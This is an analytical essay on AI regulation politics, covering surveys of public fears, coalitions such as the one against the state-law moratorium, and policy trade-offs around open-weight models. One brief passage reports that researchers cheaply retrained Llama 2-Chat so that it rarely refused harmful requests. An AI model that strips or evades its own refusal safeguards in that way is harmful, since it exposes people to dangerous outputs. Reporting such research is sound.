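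People who placed AI exactly halfway between opportunity and risk supported regulation less than those who saw mainly opportunity. If only perceived risk mattered, their support should have fallen between that of this group and that of people who saw mainly risk. Some may have chosen the middle answer to every question, which would pull their support for regulation down towards 4, the middle of the scale.

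The researchers also ran an experiment that was less vulnerable to such habits. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People picked the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, apparently just because it came first. But the order was random, so this habit didn't favour any kind of rule.

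Proposals were about 12 percentage points more likely to win if they aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if they put governments in charge instead of firms. People who saw AI as a greater risk preferred safety more strongly, but their fear had much less influence on whom they wanted to write the rules. Fear of AI and distrust of companies could be separate. Or many fearful people could distrust companies and governments equally, so that choosing between the two wouldn't reveal their distrust.

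The 2023 German survey asked people directly whether they feared losing control of AI. According to Cremaschi and colleagues, 48% of those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable thought the EU's planned AI rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear. How people intended to vote barely predicted whether they had this fear.

However, the fear barely predicted whether someone wanted any legal requirements for AI, because 90% of Germans did, which left little disagreement to explain. It did help predict how strict people thought the rules should be.

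### Five quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies tested which arguments about AI appeal to American voters. Its sample of almost 6,200 included extra voters from Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Toscano and Stone showed people five quotations, in random order and without naming the speakers. One quotation was from David Sacks, an investor who was then advising President Trump on AI.

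| Speaker | What the quotation said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a duty | 32% |

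Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him, while only 18% disagreed with Altman. Both men praise AI in the quotations, but Altman promises scientific progress, while Andreessen says people have a moral obligation to pursue AI. Many people who like the idea of faster science evidently don't feel that obligation.

Hiding the names was a good way to reduce cue-taking, since Republicans couldn't agree with Hawley merely because of his party. But the quotations aren't evenly matched. Leo's is so undemanding that an accelerationist could accept it, whereas Hawley's contains several accusations. Someone who worried about wages but didn't believe that AI threatened liberty might not have known how to respond to Hawley's.

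We also can't tell from the published shares, without each person's set of answers, whether the same people agreed with Leo and Hawley. Since 60% agreed with one and 44% with the other, anywhere from 4% to 44% of voters could have agreed with both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 26%. A much larger overlap would suggest that the opinions had a common source, or at least that some people agreed with everything.

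The institute has campaigned against preemption, but it says it tried to word the survey neutrally. Some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

### Trust in government, in companies and in AI

Distrust of unchecked power should make people distrust governments, AI companies and AI systems alike. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in all three and found that people who trusted one tended to trust the others. Trust in government correlated with trust in companies at 0.50 and with trust in AI at 0.39. Trust in companies correlated with trust in AI at 0.67.

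The three kinds of trust nevertheless differed in how they related to support for slowing AI development, as the table shows. The last column gives the change in support, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), when one kind of trust rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same. The figures also account for people's demographics, politics and exposure to AI.

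| Trust in | Simple correlation with support for slowing AI | Change in support, other trust held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Government | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 |
| AI systems | −0.46 | −0.37 |

Among people who trust AI companies and AI systems equally, those who trust the government more are likely to want more regulation. Trust in government seems irrelevant when considered alone, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust those see less need to slow AI down.

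Someone who distrusts everyone has reasons both to support and to oppose AI regulation, because distrust of companies makes it look necessary and distrust of the government makes it look useless or dangerous. Two people with the same general distrust could easily end up on opposite sides if one distrusted companies a little more and the other distrusted the government a little more.

Imprecise questions make correlations look weaker, so the three kinds of trust might be more closely related than they appear in the raw figures. A standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas. For trust in government and in companies, that gives 0.50 / √(0.64 × 0.76), or about 0.72. The corrected figure is about 0.51 for government and AI, and 0.81 for companies and AI. All three are still below 1, so the attitudes are related but distinct. The correlation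 between trust in companies and trust in AI is high enough that many people may not separate a chatbot from the firm that makes it.

Part of the connection may come from the survey's format. People rated governments and companies in the same list, which began by describing them as parts of AI systems. Someone who moved every slider to about the same place would appear to have one consistent attitude.

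The seven-country survey also suggests that trust in government and trust in companies are distinct. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for government rules over company rules was stronger among people with more trust in their government and weaker among people with more trust in technology firms. Even those who trusted the firms slightly preferred government rules. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so they deserve less weight than the main results.

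In the 2023 American survey, perceived risk predicted people's views on AI policy much better than any kind of trust did. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their analysis, the share of variance it explained rose from 28% to 46% for views on slowing AI down and from 20% to 46% for views on banning its most advanced forms. But people answered the questions about harm and policy in the same sitting, so some may have exaggerated the harm to justify a ban they already wanted. An experiment that changed how dangerous people thought AI was could test whether their policy views changed as a result.

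### Why the surveys disagree about ideology

The surveys seem to contradict one another on whether political outlook affects support for regulation.

| Survey | Where and when | What people judged | Political difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | US, May 2021 | Whether AI should be "regulated by the government" | Conservatives less supportive |
| Bullock and colleagues | US, May–July 2023 | Slowing AI down; banning its most advanced forms | None on slowing; conservatives more supportive of bans |
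| Cremaschi and colleagues | Germany, June 2023 | Whether there should be legal requirements | Left 94%, right 88% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Britain, published 2025 | Whether laws would make them more comfortable | Left 76%, right 70% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Seven countries, December 2025 | Whether "AI requires regulation" | No clear difference |

Wording probably explains some of this. "Regulated by the government" names the regulator, so a conservative who wants AI under control but dislikes the state has a reason to say no. The same person can agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining that courts, professional bodies or the industry would regulate it. In 2021 both the public and a separate group of 425 computing and analytics students supported "careful management" of AI more strongly than government regulation. The students supported careful management more strongly than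 the public did, but their support for government regulation was no higher.

Wording can't fully explain the change, because the 2023 American survey also mentioned government regulation and found no political difference in views on slowing AI down. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and conservatives may have become worried enough to accept more help from the government. A new president can't explain the change, since Joe Biden was in office during both surveys. But the 2023 measure also included support for public campaigns, which conservatives could back without wanting new laws.

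Conservatives' support for bans is harder to explain if distrust of the state matters most to them. Two of the three bans in the survey would have been global, and a global ban would require far more government power than most licensing schemes. Perhaps supporters were thinking about the machines and not about who would enforce the ban.

Country also matters. In a typical survey, two-thirds of Americans identify with one of two parties, whereas German researchers had to sort voters for several parties into left, right and other. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated one average effect of ideology across seven countries. If right-wing Americans were less supportive of regulation and right-wing Indians more supportive, the average could be close to zero even though ideology mattered in both countries. They also measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the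 government's responsibilities, which would miss a conservative whose main concerns were religion and family.

A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning each half of a sample one of the two wordings. If conservatives reacted only to the word "government", the political gap should appear only in the half whose question uses that word.

### Whether any survey measures all three fears

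None of these seven surveys directly measures all three fears (AI takeover, corporate dominance and government abuse of power) in the same people. The table lists the closest questions in each survey.

| Survey | AI takeover | Corporate dominance | Government abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Conscious robots | None | Over-policing |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Unmanageable technology in general | Technology serving profit | None about abuse |
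| Lundgren and Tallberg | AI as a general risk | Trust in technology firms | Trust in government |
| Sippy and colleagues | None | Views on big business in general | Police and welfare uses of AI |
| Toscano and Stone | Fines if an AI "goes rogue" | Hawley's quotation about a rich elite | None |
| Bullock and colleagues | Human extinction | Trust in AI companies | Trust in governments to regulate |
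| Cremaschi and colleagues | AI becoming uncontrollable | None | Surveillance, if people brought it up |

The survey by Bullock and colleagues comes closest to showing a shared outlook. People who thought AI was more dangerous also trusted AI companies less (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation with trust in government was much weaker (−0.12), but two of the three questions about government asked whether it had the power to regulate AI. Someone who fears a tyrannical state might answer that it has plenty of power, and that answer would count as trust.

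The questions about companies have a similar problem. One was whether the creators of an AI can control all its present and future versions. A person who says yes may be more afraid of corporate dominance, because that fear is about companies fully controlling powerful AI. The measure of danger combines human extinction with harm of any kind to the respondent, other Americans and future generations, so a high score could come from worry about scams or lost jobs.

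The correlations also cover the whole sample, combining committed partisans with people who ignore politics. An overall correlation of −0.39 therefore fits both the worldview hypothesis and the coalition hypothesis.

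## Where people with different motives agree on policy and where they split

No survey has measured all three fears properly, so it helps to look at what people do. If the worldview hypothesis is right and one outlook unites the fears, politicians and campaigners who cooperate on one AI policy should usually cooperate on the next, whereas if the fears are separate, alliances should break up when the bill changes. Converse found that political elites hold more consistent opinions than voters do, so the hypothesis is more likely to hold for them than for the public.

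### What each fear recommends

Each column of the table describes someone with only that fear. In a state-run AI project, a government builds the most advanced AI itself or takes over the companies that build it.

| Policy | AI takeover | Corporate dominance | Government abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing the most capable models | For: someone checks a model before it can do harm | Divided: it restrains big companies but may shut out small ones | Against: officials can refuse licences to their critics |
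| Freedom to publish open-weight models | Against: nobody can recall a dangerous model | For: people depend less on a few suppliers | Mostly for: officials can't easily cut users off |
| Liability | Weakly for: it encourages care, but nobody could pay for extinction | For: companies pay for the harm they do | Mostly for: courts decide, and nobody needs an official's permission |
| Antitrust | Mostly against: more rivals make it harder to slow down | For: it breaks up private power | Divided: big companies can help the state spy, but prosecutors choose whom to sue |
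| State-run AI project | Divided: it ends the race between companies but may speed up one between countries | Divided: it removes private owners but may enrich contractors | Against: the state controls the most powerful tool |
| Pause | For: researchers gain time | Mostly for: the companies stop gaining power, though today's leaders keep their lead | Divided: the state gets no stronger AI, but inspectors gain power |

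Liability is the only policy that all three of these people favour, at least weakly. On the other five, the fears conflict, so someone with all three has to decide which danger is worst.

The details of a proposal can also change who supports it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, funded through long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. A socialist who likes public ownership could oppose this as a subsidy to those companies, a libertarian as a step towards a state monopoly, and a safety researcher as the start of a race with China.

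### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, so a hospital can use capable AI without renting it from a company that might raise the price. Officials also can't cut off users of these models by pressuring one supplier, which is what the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic block access to two models.

For the same reason, nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept spreading. Later that year, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Llama 2-Chat, a successor that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, so that it rarely refused them.

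An invented example shows how someone might decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Suppose a dangerous model does 1 unit of harm a month. If the developer controls access, it withdraws the model after one month. If the weights are public, the harm continues for 24 months, until people have built defences, so publishing adds 23 units of harm. The expected added harm is 1.15 units if the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and 0.023 units if the chance is 0.1%. Someone who thinks that weakening big companies and the state is worth 0.5 units of harm should support publishing the safer model but not the riskier one. People with different fears may therefore agree about most models and disagree only about the most capable.

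Open weights also spread power less than their supporters hope. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and they can stop releasing the weights at any time. Governments can download the weights too. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on one of Meta's models. If an open-weight model had been as good as Claude, the Pentagon could have used it instead of asking Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance. People who fear the state therefore have reason both to support open weights and to worry about them.

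One compromise is for a company to sell access to a model first and publish the weights a year later if nothing has gone wrong. That would give defenders time to prepare, but it would also give the company a year's head start, which critics of corporate dominance want to prevent.

### Divided critics of big companies

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, people who distrusted large companies split over open weights. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

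The duty of care also covered modified copies, unless someone had spent at least $10 million retraining them. A company that publishes its model's weights can't monitor how people use the model or block dangerous users, as a company that sells access can, so it would have run a greater risk of being sued over what strangers did.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who has long campaigned against the influence of money in politics, supported the bill. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has competed with much larger companies for decades, and feared the bill would harm open-source AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt universities and small developers, partly because of the shutdown rule. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already limited that rule to copies under the developer's control, but the duty of care remained.

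Lessig and Mozilla could agree that a few companies had too much power and still disagree about whether the bill would restrain those companies or discourage them from publishing the free models their smaller rivals relied on. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither prediction was tested.

### The preemption fight

A much broader coalition formed in 2025, after the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to Gage, opponents of this moratorium included Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left and Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Rand Paul on the right. More than 290 state legislators also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

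The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, came close to winning but voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had accepted a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, then decided that the exceptions were too weak. The compromise collapsed over those exceptions, though some of her allies were concerned about corporate power or states' rights, and others about human extinction.

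Supporters of preemption tried a second time that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and again in June 2026, when House members released a draft (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). Most of the other entries in the table come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which follows the Electronic Privacy Information Center's campaign against preemption.

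| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress passed the defence bill without it |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | State laws stayed on the books |
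| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A 269-page draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of leading laboratories | House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of them had co-written it |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | EPIC told the commission that it has no such power |
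| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

The coalition has been better at stopping bills in Congress than at protecting state laws from the president. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement, which relies on notifying people, dropped important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ousted a state senator. Voters may not have chosen him because of the bill, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

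On November 19, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones. A ceiling would prevent states from requiring more of developers than the federal government does. The two kinds of preemption appeal to opposing groups.

A floor would not give the technology industry what it has asked for, because companies would still face different rules in different states. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, almost entirely through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Under a floor, someone would also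 have to decide which laws protect people more. A law that made chatbots verify users' ages, for example, might protect children better but weaken adults' privacy.

Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes this as a chance for light-touch regulation. Many of the people who defeated the moratorium want much more regulation than that.

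### Agreement without shared reasons

The law professor Cass Sunstein described such alliances in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who disagree about basic principles can often agree on a particular decision. Some want to save an endangered species because they think animals have rights, others because the species might yield a medicine, and others because its loss could damage an ecosystem. They can all support the same law without settling who is right. Sunstein thought judges often decide cases this way, and that such agreements help people with deep disagreements live together.

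He also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly all Americans support free speech, for example, but they argue about whether it protects unlimited election spending.

The members of the coalition against the moratorium didn't need a common worldview to oppose it, so their alliance is poor evidence that they had one. Their agreement also didn't settle which federal law they should pass instead.

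Such a coalition can stop a bill more easily than it can write one. Suppose three senators all rank a moratorium last. The first most wants federal licensing, the second most wants to break up the largest AI companies, and the third, who fears federal power, most wants to keep today's state laws. The first two both rank today's state laws second. All three vote against the moratorium, but a licensing bill and a breakup bill each lose 2–1 to the existing state laws. Neither bill passes, even though two of the three senators want a new federal law.

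### The Sanders–Bannon event

Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had published 33 principles in March. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's liberty and holding AI companies accountable.

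Few people would reject those principles. Two days before the event, Trump himself told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, though he dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated. The speakers' proposals were more specific. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) and *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) describe how those proposals differed.

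| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress | President Trump, by executive action |
| Main demand | A law banning the development of superintelligence | Tougher restrictions on AI, after cutting off China |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | No American chips or technology |
| Complaint about AI companies | A handful of the world's richest people make the decisions | They want the public to bear the risk while they keep the profits |

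They make almost the same complaints about the companies, but their plans for China would be hard to combine. A treaty needs inspectors, shared technical standards and some reason for China to sign. The United States could offer to loosen chip controls in return for China's signature. But Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party, which would leave American negotiators with little to offer.

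They also disagreed about who should have the power to act. Bannon argued, correctly, that legislation would be complicated and slow. But executive action depends on the president, who had called the danger a hoax the day before and could cancel any restriction as easily as he imposed it. Someone who fears government abuse of power has good reason to prefer legislation, as Sanders did, even if it takes longer.

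The next day, Warren joined the call to slow down by backing a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said he was open to guardrails but rejected a moratorium because "we will lose the race". A politician can therefore praise the assembly's principles while opposing every law its main speakers want.

### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of the centres won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, according to Gage. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Piqua and Urbana voted to ban data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Ohio already had 125 local data centre moratoriums before the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already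 has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

Opposition extends well beyond places that held votes. Gage cites a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 people in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. About three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans opposed one.

Residents mainly object to what data centres do to their surroundings. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* lists electricity prices, water use, noise and air pollution as the campaigners' reasons. A large factory might provoke the same complaints. Some voters may also have been thinking about lost jobs or runaway AI, but the results can't show how many.

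A local ban helps people with some of these motives much more than others. It keeps nearly all the noise out of Piqua, whatever happens elsewhere. But it does almost nothing to reduce the risk of AI takeover if the developer builds in another state. For people who fear takeover, enough towns would have to refuse to make construction slow down nationally, and then other countries would have to slow down too. The benefit to people who fear corporate dominance falls in between, because every refusal costs the companies money and shows that they can lose.

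The protesters' reasons also influence what politicians offer them. In September, House leaders planned a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to protect households from higher energy costs. Such a measure could satisfy people whose complaint was their electricity bill, while letting AI companies keep building. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described an electricity-cost measure as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections, and called it "relatively toothless".

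### The statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety led an even stranger alliance two weeks after the election. On November 18 it released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, the effective accelerationist known as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed, and so did Tim Estes, chairman of the Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backed Republicans in the midterms.

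The wording of *The MisAnthropic Statement* allows people who disagree about regulation to sign it. The statement criticises Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI and accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". People who want more safety rules can sign because of the weakened pledges, and people who want fewer can sign because of the lobbying. Some signatories run AI companies of their own and may have been glad to see Anthropic criticised just before it sold shares to the public.

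The statement calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but it doesn't propose a law, and each signatory can decide what rejecting it would involve. Soares would presumably be pleased and Verdon disappointed if Anthropic gave up trying to build self-improving AI, while an end to its lobbying for regulation would give Verdon less to complain about and might give Soares more. The signatures are good evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but not that the signatories would support any policy together.

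### Agreement on more than stopping something

Some alliances last beyond one vote. Sanders, Warren, Bannon and Hawley all opposed the moratorium on state laws, and all four either already wanted strict limits on advanced AI or have since called for them. Converse accepted that people's opinions on different questions can be consistent when every question involves a group they dislike, and technology billionaires seem to be such a group for these four. That suggests populists have a lasting fear of corporate dominance. It doesn't show that the same outlook also makes them fear the state, since Bannon wants more executive action. Rand Paul, who does distrust the state, joined them in opposing the moratorium but is unlikely to vote for Sanders's ban.

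People with different motives have also passed laws that require companies to act. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz wrote the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the Senate passed it unanimously, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2.

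People with different motives also agree on protecting children. Trump's order against state AI laws told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety protections, and the FRONTIER Act would leave protections for minors in place. In October 2025 Newsom signed a California law that requires safeguards on companion chatbots and lets people sue operators whose violations injure them.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. The coalition agreed that companies should be held responsible for harm to children but disagreed about how much to restrict the products, much as it has about age verification.

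People with different motives have also agreed on transparency rules. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's shutdown rule and the broad duty of care that had worried supporters of open weights, and Anthropic endorsed it. Such a law gives early warning to people who fear AI takeover and gives people who fear companies evidence to use against them. It can also reassure people who fear the state, because no official has to approve a model.

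These successes show that AI coalitions can do more than stop things. But all are fairly narrow, and most deal with harm that people can already see. None settles who should control the most powerful AI systems, the question on which the three fears lead people to the most conflicting policies.

Even the Take It Down Act worried people who fear the state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to meet the law's removal deadline, and that people could misuse the process to silence critics. Trump had told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He signed it two months later.
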